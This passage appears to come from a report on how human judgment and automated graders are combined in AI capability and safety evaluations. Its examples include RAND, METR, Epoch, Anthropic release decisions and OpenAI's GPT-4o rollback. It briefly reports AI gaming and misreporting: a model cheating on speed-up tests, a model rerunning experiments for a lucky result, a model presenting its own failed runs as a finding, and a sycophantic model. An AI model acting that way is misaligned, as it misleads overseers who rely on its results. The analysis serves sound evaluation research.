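RAND, a US research organization, got a more favourable result. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to answer biology questions and write instructions for common laboratory techniques, and an automated grader scored the answers against rubrics. Their preliminary checks suggested that the grader was on par with human experts, but they said that only a more rigorous study could settle how accurate it was.

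*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a follow-up from RAND by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), describes the material in more detail. It includes 48 questions, each with a list of between one and 22 things that a good answer should contain. Three biologists with doctoral-level training graded one answer to each question, and RAND used the average of their grades as the standard. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote every answer, which is a real weakness given the institute's warning about graders validated only on weaker models.

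Dev and colleagues tested five newer models as graders and measured the average gap between each model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. With the experts' own rubric in a single prompt, GPT-4.1 was off by 12% and Claude 3.5 Haiku by 26%, or 1.2 and 2.6 points on a ten-point answer. Even an error of 1.2 points matters a great deal when a plan counts as "feasible" at 5, because many plans scored 4 or 6 could belong on the other side of that cutoff, though it hardly matters when an evaluator is ranking models whose averages are far apart.

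The comparison with non-experts suggests that a human check doesn't always improve on automated grading. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the same 48 answers and were off by 19% on average. After the researchers accounted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's lead over the assistants shrank to 1.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 therefore did at least about as well, at less than a thousandth of the cost by RAND's estimate. If a developer had such assistants correct the program's grades, it could call the results "human-reviewed" even though the corrections might make them slightly less accurate.

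More elaborate rubrics didn't reliably help. When a model rewrote the rubric for a separate test of harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 10% to 44% of the scale. The institute can still revise its petunia rubric, since an expert fixing one ambiguous line is different from a model rewriting the whole text. But whoever changes a rubric needs to repeat the comparison with experts afterwards.

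Evaluators who build biological tests often try to avoid needing experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, prefers fully automatic scoring, then a validated LLM judge, and turns to manual scoring by experts only "in the worst case". It also advises making any human scoring as unambiguous and objective as possible. But a rubric that leaves less room for judgment also limits what an expert can add to automated scoring.

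### Mistakes that experts agree on

When several experts independently reject the same grade, the most likely explanation is that the grade is wrong. *From Intention To Implementation* (2024) comes close to testing this. Three experts reviewed an LLM judge's verdicts step by step on 18 AI-written biomedical protocols and decided by majority vote whether each verdict was valid.

| What the judge assessed | Verdicts the experts upheld | Agreement among the experts (Fleiss' kappa) |
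|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 91% | 0.66 |
| Detail | 89% | 0.92 |
| Structure | 76% | 0.90 |
| Logical soundness | 75% | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 71% | 0.95 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, to more than two. On correctness, the experts rejected 29% of the judge's verdicts and rarely disagreed with one another, which is good evidence that the judge made real mistakes. On completeness, they rejected far fewer verdicts but agreed less, so some of those rejections may reflect one expert's idea of how much is enough. The experts read the judge's reasons before deciding, which may have made them too accepting, so the true error rates could be higher. However, the protocols all served one research objective, and the judge is now two years old.

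In the microscope study, the LLM judge declined to decide 20% of the items. A cell biologist could settle 63% of these, apparently by opening files that the judge had never received. Here the biologist added evidence rather than better judgment, so giving the judge the same files might fix much of the problem. The study is also another example of how high agreement can hide missed failures when failures are rare. The judge and the biologist agreed on 97% of the items marked critical, but the judge caught only four of the eight failures that the biologist found among 221 items.

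### Code that passes its tests

In software, expert judgments can be compared with the results of automated tests, without any LLM judge. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the program now behaves as it should. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, wanted to know whether the people who maintain these projects would accept such fixes. For its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests.

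METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed automated grading. To measure how often maintainers accept human work, it mixed in 47 fixes that human developers had written and the projects had accepted long ago. The maintainers, who weren't told who had written what, accepted only 68% of these 47. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose fixes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the automated pass rate was on average 24 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

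The human rate comes from a sample of 47, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's averages imply a gap of about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so the main result holds. It also holds under a more lenient standard, which counted a fix as successful if the maintainers thought it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. The models' scores under that standard were still roughly half their scores on the tests.

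If anything, the set-up favoured the models, because the maintainers knew that the fixes had passed automated tests and METR asked them to overlook that the models had written no new tests. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable work.

The reasons for rejection matter more than the number of rejections. Some fixes didn't solve the problem or broke another part of the program, which were real errors that the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, and the tests didn't measure style. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more fixes that passed without working properly. Most of the improvement from Claude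 Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

The maintainers' standard is the better one for forecasting how soon AI will do a software engineer's job. But part of it is irrelevant to estimating the risk of AI-written cyberattacks, since an attacker has no reason to care whether a working tool is tidy. Only the rejections for code that doesn't work should lower an estimate of that risk. Counting the other rejections too would make the model look safer than it is.

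The grading standard can greatly change a headline figure. METR's "time horizon" for a model is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that the exact values are unstable because SWE-bench contains a narrow range of task lengths.

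The maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of the problems. The sample was small, so one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR hadn't chosen it at random. There is reason to expect the tests to reject at least some valid fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that coding tests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every correct solution.

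### How much would a second expert change?

If a third of the human-written code that these projects once accepted could fail a second review, some of the changed grades in any re-grading exercise reflect ordinary disagreement between experts. Having another expert re-grade the first expert's work would show how many.

*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an unsigned research note, reports figures that appear to come from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. In these figures, the automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An expert re-grading the results would therefore change 34% of the automated grader's verdicts, compared with 29% of another expert's. Reported alone, the 34% would look like a damning error rate, even though most of that disagreement would also occur with a human grader.

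Both agreement figures are highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's, so the averages may overstate how well the program grades the models that matter most for risk. The program was also built on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less when it graded capable OpenAI models. An outside evaluator would want separate figures for the newest models.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart by hand

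The research group Epoch AI ranks models with an index that combines their benchmark results. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

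Nobody had re-graded the benchmarks, so the gap isn't evidence that their automated graders made mistakes. The index and the hand-graded tasks measure different work. Writing about an earlier round in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch's tasks include planning research and designing graphics, which have no answer key. The International Network warned of the same tendency to test whatever a machine can score.

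Some of the faults Epoch's staff found would be faults at any organization. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automated grader that checked only whether the report contained a clear finding could have given the report credit. Other faults depend more on the organization. Fable 5.1 made a chart that Epoch considered too cluttered for its style, but a different employer might have used it.

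The size of the gap deserves some caution. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks. Each task was therefore worth nine points of the average, so a model that failed two tasks outright while its rival completed them would fall 18 points behind. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 65%. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Dropping tasks that models have mastered is reasonable if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but it lowers the models' scores.

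Grading by hand takes more work than running most benchmarks. A model could apply Epoch's rubric instead, but this would need careful checking first, because Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks, including those that involve judgment, than on clearly defined ones.

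## Release decisions that rested on human opinion

The experts who re-graded petunia plans and software fixes were correcting automated results. In 2026, Anthropic found that automated results were no longer informative for some of its most serious safety questions, so it relied mainly on human judgment. Two groups of outside reviewers accepted its conclusions but criticized the human evidence behind them.

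### Tests that models had outgrown

Developers design many dangerous-capability tests to rule a danger out. They pick a task that any dangerous model could do, so a model that fails it can't be dangerous in that way. A pass is weaker evidence, because a harmless model might manage the task too. Suppose a model that could do a researcher's job would always pass. If one in ten of the models that couldn't do the job also pass, a pass makes the odds that a new model can do it ten times as high. If nine in ten of them pass, the odds rise by only about 11%. By then the test is saturated, because a pass is barely informative and the failures that used to reassure people have become rare.

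Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". A model that can do AI research might speed up AI development so much that existing ways of assessing and reducing risk no longer work. One test asks the model to rewrite code so that it runs faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones. Another test required a fourfold speed-up in training a small language model, and Opus 4.6 achieved 34-fold. It still failed a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it handled 66% of the harder cases and needed 90% to pass.

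Harder tests would help, but a task that takes a researcher several weeks is expensive to write, and there may be no simple way to score it. Anthropic said it might build some of these tests but might also have to rely more on expert judgment, as it already did when assessing biological weapons risks.

High scores also need checking. In April, Anthropic reported that its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found two new ways to cheat on these tests. It moved the slow part of a program outside the timed section, and it trained a forecasting model on the data used to grade that model. Anthropic excluded the runs with such problems and had people check every top-scoring run.

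### Sixteen colleagues and one question

The main evidence for Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 Anthropic technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. The survey included people in general research and infrastructure roles because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate.

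Eleven people said this was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher. Anthropic then contacted these five. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their forecast, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier standard or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It published the result that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

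The staff's comments were more informative than the count. They said the model missed consequences of its changes that no test covered, was slow to revise a plan when new information arrived, and lost track of large codebases. The broken-leg argument for human judgment applies well here because the staff were watching the model do the job in question.

Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity were less useful. These ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. People in different jobs could easily gain different amounts, but a range that wide may also mean they were measuring different things.

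Anthropic didn't present the survey as conclusive. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was unclear how much margin remained. It also took most of the precautions that crossing the threshold would have required, which limited the harm if the survey was wrong but didn't make the survey better evidence. The required level of security was already in place, and Anthropic prepared a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

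### METR's objections

METR, which had earlier asked maintainers to review AI-written code, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR rated each of its objections, calling an issue "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim and "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

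| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50% | Significant |
| People may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research | Significant |
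| Anthropic contacted again only the people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The survey's small sample was a less serious flaw than its lowest answer option, which covered both a 1% chance and a 40% chance. If all 16 staff members had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic would have reported the same "0 of 16", even though a 40% chance is not a very low risk. Surveying 1,600 such people would have produced "0 of 1,600". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

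The second round of questions had the same defect as the check on the petunia plans, where experts looked only at plans the automated judge had passed. Contacting only the five people with alarming answers could reduce the number of alarming answers but not increase it. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher than Anthropic meant, but nobody asked them. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic had a good reason to clear up contradictory answers, but it could have avoided most of the problem by asking all 16 the same follow-up questions.

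The survey's wording was a further, smaller problem. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and the most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought the wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it didn't object to telling them what the survey was for.

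The published count was also wrong because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which METR called a significant issue in its review of the original report. One of the five people Anthropic contacted again had clearly been answering a different question, but never directly answered the right one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no usable answer.

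METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded mainly by its own measurements of the model and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public access, that anyone was using the model to automate dangerous research. Anthropic didn't have that second piece of evidence in February, when it had to decide whether to release the model. METR's agreement in May is therefore better support for the conclusion that the risk was very low than for Anthropic's decision in February.

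### What developers believed about their own speed

METR's doubts about self-reports came partly from a trial it had published in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI.

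These skilled people were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered their own recent work. It is reasonable to doubt that Anthropic's staff could do better with the harder question of what a model might do in three months with tools that didn't exist yet. METR was especially sceptical of forecasts from people who hadn't used a model for long, and asked Anthropic to describe how much access the respondents had had.

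However, the developers in the trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff overrate it too, their view that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher is more reassuring than it looks, because their bias would have pushed them toward the opposite answer. METR argued that such answers are unreliable, but didn't claim that they were biased in one direction. The trial also measured speed on individual tasks with the tools of early 2025. It shows that confident professionals can misjudge AI's effect on their work, but not how much Anthropic's staff misjudged a later model.

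In September, in findings that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.1, METR suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which they had put at around fourfold on average. Anthropic had never equated that figure with overall research progress, which it estimated had less than doubled, because research also depends on computing power and extra effort brings diminishing returns.

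### Anthropic's response

Anthropic came closest to replying directly with two corrections. METR updated its review, expecting Anthropic to state that one person had never directly answered the question and that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. In return, METR removed two objections. The lowest answer option, "below 50%", couldn't be corrected afterwards, because nobody can tell what respondents really thought from a tick beside it.

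Anthropic's practice changed, though it isn't clear how much METR's criticism contributed. METR sent the company a draft list of objections on March 25, two weeks before Anthropic published its findings on Mythos Preview. The findings included a new survey of 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time Anthropic published the answers without contacting respondents again, and added that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. This is a better way to report a survey, because readers can see what people said and decide for themselves whether to share the developer's doubts.

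The two surveys also suggest that polling people is a poor way to notice that a model is close to a threshold, because the results hardly changed when the model improved sharply. Five of 16 people gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6 before the follow-up, and five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as a striking leap in capability. However, the numbers are small, and the respondents and the wording may have differed.

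Anthropic's main argument about Mythos Preview was broader than the survey. The company had used the model extensively, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, but tried to do so with examples. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four errors, some after asking for a fact-check. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. A specialist can assess such examples without trusting Anthropic's opinion of them, but a few chosen failures can't show how often the model fails.

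Anthropic's September report on Mythos 5.1 did not rely on a staff survey for this question. Daily use remained the most important evidence, but Anthropic added an automated test called CoBench. In this test, a model starts from a past point in the company's records and tries to diagnose a fault that engineers later solved. An automated grader compares the diagnosis with the cause the engineers found, so the test depends on human work but not on human opinion. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The 85% threshold is a judgment, though, and outsiders can't rerun the test because it uses the company's private records.

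METR also examined Mythos 5.1 before release. It had ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers from Anthropic and an interview with one of the company's employees. In METR's own tests, the model did best on tasks with clear, frequent feedback and performed below expert level on those that needed the most judgment. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Some of this evidence came from Anthropic, but readers no longer had to rely on the company's interpretation alone.

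### What people and programs contributed on biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the time of Mythos Preview, the higher one concerned help with new weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic already applied protections suited to the lower threshold, so the main open question was whether the model crossed the higher one. Anthropic limited access to selected partners largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, not because of its answer to that question. It said that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

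Anthropic combined expert opinion, trials with human participants, and automated tests. For each it named a result that it would consider notable:

| Evidence | Result for Mythos Preview | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median 2, and nobody gave a 4 | For the higher threshold, a 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three |
| Biologists write a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.3 critical failures out of 18, on average | Fewer than 1.8 |
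| Ten biologists plan a catastrophic attack | No plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed | One such plan, clearly better than with earlier models |
| Automated tests of long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | Above 0.80 |
| Automated test of virology questions with images | 0.57 | 0.22, the experts' average |
| Automated test of designing RNA sequences | Above three-quarters of 57 human participants, below the best | Above three-quarters of them, with a second mark at the best |

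On their own, most of the automated results would have suggested a model at or above the level of many specialists. In the two trials, however, every plan or protocol had serious flaws. The experts found that the model summarized published research quickly and well, but tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that would work, and presented guesses as confidently as established facts. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on human judgment to conclude that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

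The protocol trial best combined human judgment with fixed rules. None of the biologists had weapons expertise. Twelve used Mythos Preview and six used only the internet, and graders marked each protocol against 96 points and 18 steps at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. The group with the model did significantly better. Because there was a comparison group, Anthropic did not have to ask participants whether they thought the model had helped. However, the groups were small, and comparisons with older models are less reliable because participants in the Claude Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

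Even in this trial, people had to decide how few critical failures would count as an important signal. In earlier rounds, fewer than 4.5 would have counted. In February, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of turning a protocol into a real virus. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect its result. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have been an important signal under the old threshold but not under the new one. The reason for the change may be sound, and Anthropic made the change before publishing any result for Mythos Preview. But a reader who sees only that 4.3 is well above 1.8 will think the result was clearer than it was.

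The experts' ratings also had limits. Several experts noticed that the model seemed most helpful in subjects they knew least about, and one warned that this might be because they could not recognize its mistakes there. Anthropic's rule for a notable result required the top mark of 4 from at least three people, but Anthropic had asked only two experts in chemical weapons, so the model could not have met the rule in chemistry even if both had given it a 4.

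### Mythos 5.1 and the demand for more experts

The pattern was similar for Mythos 5.1, except that Anthropic now defined the higher threshold by whether the model could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic reported that the biology experts' median rating was again 2, and that biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. The three chemistry specialists disagreed sharply, as described earlier. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks, and in one of eight attempts at the RNA task it outperformed the best human participant at predicting how sequences would behave. Anthropic called the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and again gave more weight to the weaknesses that people reported, especially poor strategic judgment and a lack of new ideas.

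Automated tests would struggle to detect some of these weaknesses. For example, Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found, and only someone who knew the field would notice. Reviewers also found that some of the doses it gave were guesses, and that it readily revised some plans when a user challenged them. These observations are the best argument for keeping experts in the process.

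The ratings are less reliable for two reasons. The experts rated scenarios they had developed with the model, so they were partly assessing their own work. Participants also generally used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that some of the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. If so, the experts may have underrated the final model. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence.

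An outside review in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not crossed the higher threshold, but objected that the decision depended far too much on the subjective judgments of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It asked Anthropic to recruit more experts.

A small panel can easily miss a minority of experts who have seen something important. If one in five qualified experts would give a model the highest rating, a panel of three would have a 51% chance of including none of them, compared with 13% for a panel of nine and 1% for a panel of 20. But a larger panel doesn't remove the need for a better method, because 20 experts who all use the same weakened version of a model would all underrate it.

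The reviewers did not want the decision to rest on human judgment alone, however many experts took part. They also asked for new automated tests of the hardest steps in making a weapon, because expert studies may become too slow as models improve. They questioned whether Anthropic had tested the model fairly in the RNA task. They estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times as many resources, and asked to see whether a larger computing budget would raise the model's score. Like the doubts about the expert ratings, this objection to an automated test suggests that the model may be more capable than the results imply.

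Their final request was for independent checks. Anthropic had published METR's findings on the automation of AI research, but no comparable outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Many of its experts came from outside the company, but an outside expert who spends a few hours with the model and fills in Anthropic's form contributes one rating. An independent assessor would also examine how Anthropic chose the experts, which version of the model they tested and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence it collected.

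### When OpenAI overruled its testers

OpenAI made the opposite mistake in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had no measurement to support that impression, and the automated evaluations and small-scale user trials had looked good. The updated model was so flattering that it endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

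In its account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that none of its pre-release evaluations had specifically measured sycophancy, and that it had been wrong to release the update over the testers' concerns. It promised to block future releases based on such qualitative warnings, even when the quantitative results looked good.

OpenAI's testers were raising an alarm, while Anthropic's staff and experts were giving reassurance. Only one person has to notice a real fault for an alarm to be useful, and a false alarm leads only to some further investigation. Reassurance requires that the people consulted would have noticed any danger, which is much harder to establish with 16 colleagues or three chemists. Evaluators can therefore consistently take a few testers' unease seriously and still reject a small panel's approval as proof of safety. However, OpenAI's mistake doesn't show how often such unease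 is justified, because nobody publishes accounts of the warnings that came to nothing.

### What it took to convince informed readers

Both sets of reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusions, so neither was simply hostile to the company. Neither gave a finding more weight because people had produced it. They asked how many people took part, what they were asked, which version they used and whether anyone outside the company could check the result. Most of these questions would also apply to an automated test. These reviewers are a small and specialized audience, and an official with an afternoon to read a system card may well find "0 of 16 researchers" more convincing than they did.

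Outside review also has limits. METR works under a confidentiality agreement with Anthropic, which had the right to veto publication of the entire review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR disclosed the veto and hopes to limit such rights to removing sensitive details. Readers still can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a more damaging review to be published. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, was authorized to request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so, and recommends requesting one next time.

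Such scrutiny now extends to other developers. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (*june 2026 progress report*, 2026). For Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a research centre in Norway compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to see how transparent they were and how far outsiders could verify them. It did not evaluate the models. A panel of experts can pass that kind of examination only if the developer publishes enough for someone else to repeat the panel's work or find its mistakes.

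## When human checking corrects the grader and when it only approves

A reviewer who changes none of 1,000 automated grades may have confirmed that the grader is accurate, or may have trusted it and stopped reading. Researchers have tested how well people check machine output by showing them examples with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. A few hundred careful human grades can also correct a count based on thousands of automated ones.

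### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. In safety grading, an error of omission leaves a dangerous answer marked as safe.

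*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
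|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table probably overstates the harm, since good suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, and it has no figure for unaided readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a separate simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided baseline.

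People can also trust a machine too little, so frequent disagreement with it doesn't prove good oversight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with the help of a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians who had the model may have rejected good suggestions or asked for help poorly.

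### Labels made after seeing the machine's answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when people review a model's labels instead of making their own. In the main experiment, annotators tagged 200 quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

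A majority of annotators working unaided chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When other annotators saw GPT-4's choices first, the figure was 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, measured against the human labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels hadn't changed. Annotators who saw the suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI did little to keep them from being swayed.

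The second set of labels may not be worse, since many quotes had no single right answer and the suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. But researchers can't use these labels to validate GPT-4, because GPT-4 helped to produce them. Expert annotators are susceptible too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), their agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

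### How much reviewers can add

The clearest case of reviewers improving machine output comes from Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. They had planted mistakes in about 30% of the answers, so accepting every answer would have been right about 70% of the time. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and the last saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

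| What reviewers saw | Seconds per correct verdict | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Reviewers with the article raised accuracy from 70% to 86%, a large gain for people with no special training. Reviewers with the AI explanation missed most of the mistakes, but their accuracy was only five points lower because they rejected hardly any right answers.

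The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations because Irons and colleagues prompted the AI to justify each answer, and this group had no article to check them against. But a reviewer who reads an LLM judge's reasons without opening the transcript is in much the same position.

Whether reviewers help also depends on how good the grader already is. If e is the share of automated grades that are wrong, d the share of wrong grades that reviewers correct and f the share of right grades that they spoil, the change in accuracy is

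e × d − (1 − e) × f

For the group with the whole article, this is 0.30 × 0.74 − 0.70 × 0.09, or a gain of about 16 points. If the same people reversed right and wrong grades at the same rates when reviewing a grader that is wrong only 5% of the time, the change would be 0.05 × 0.74 − 0.95 × 0.09, a loss of about five points that would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%. To improve on such a grader, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong grade as a right one, and the article group was only about eight times as likely.

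Real reviewers might reverse fewer grades if they rarely found mistakes. They would then overturn fewer correct grades but also miss more incorrect ones. A developer can limit mistaken reversals by having a second expert check each reversal before accepting it.

### Conditions for an accuracy gain

Reviewers should grade an item before they see the machine's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and the labelling experiments show why it matters. Grading first takes more effort, because reviewers can't just skim the machine's verdict.

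*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much disagreement a blind human check can reveal. Two people graded 60 outputs of an AI application without knowing that an automated release check had passed 40 and failed 20. The published agreement figures imply that one person passed 14 of the 20 failures and failed six of the 40 passes, while the other passed 18 and failed four. Each would therefore have changed at least a third of the results. They weren't necessarily right, because they agreed with each other only weakly (a kappa of 0.36) and the automated check also covers technical details that they may not have considered.

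Reviewers also have to know the subject. When the suggestion was wrong, experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as less experienced ones. The research assistants in RAND's biology comparison did no better than the program.

Reviewers also need enough time. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said that people who oversee an algorithm for banning Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A reviewer who has to get through 1,000 answers in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is barely enough to read a long answer, let alone check a chemical procedure.

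A careful reviewer can't improve a result without the power to change it. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with an update to GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. When reviewers correct automated grades, the published figure has to include their corrections, and a report can show that it does by giving the count before and after review.

Finally, reviewers should see both items the grader passed and items it failed. The UK institute's experts, by contrast, graded only the plans that the judge had passed. In a test for harmful answers, the usual shortcut is to check only the answers the grader flagged. Reviewers can then remove false alarms but can't find harmful answers the grader missed, so every correction makes the model look safer.

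### Oversight on paper

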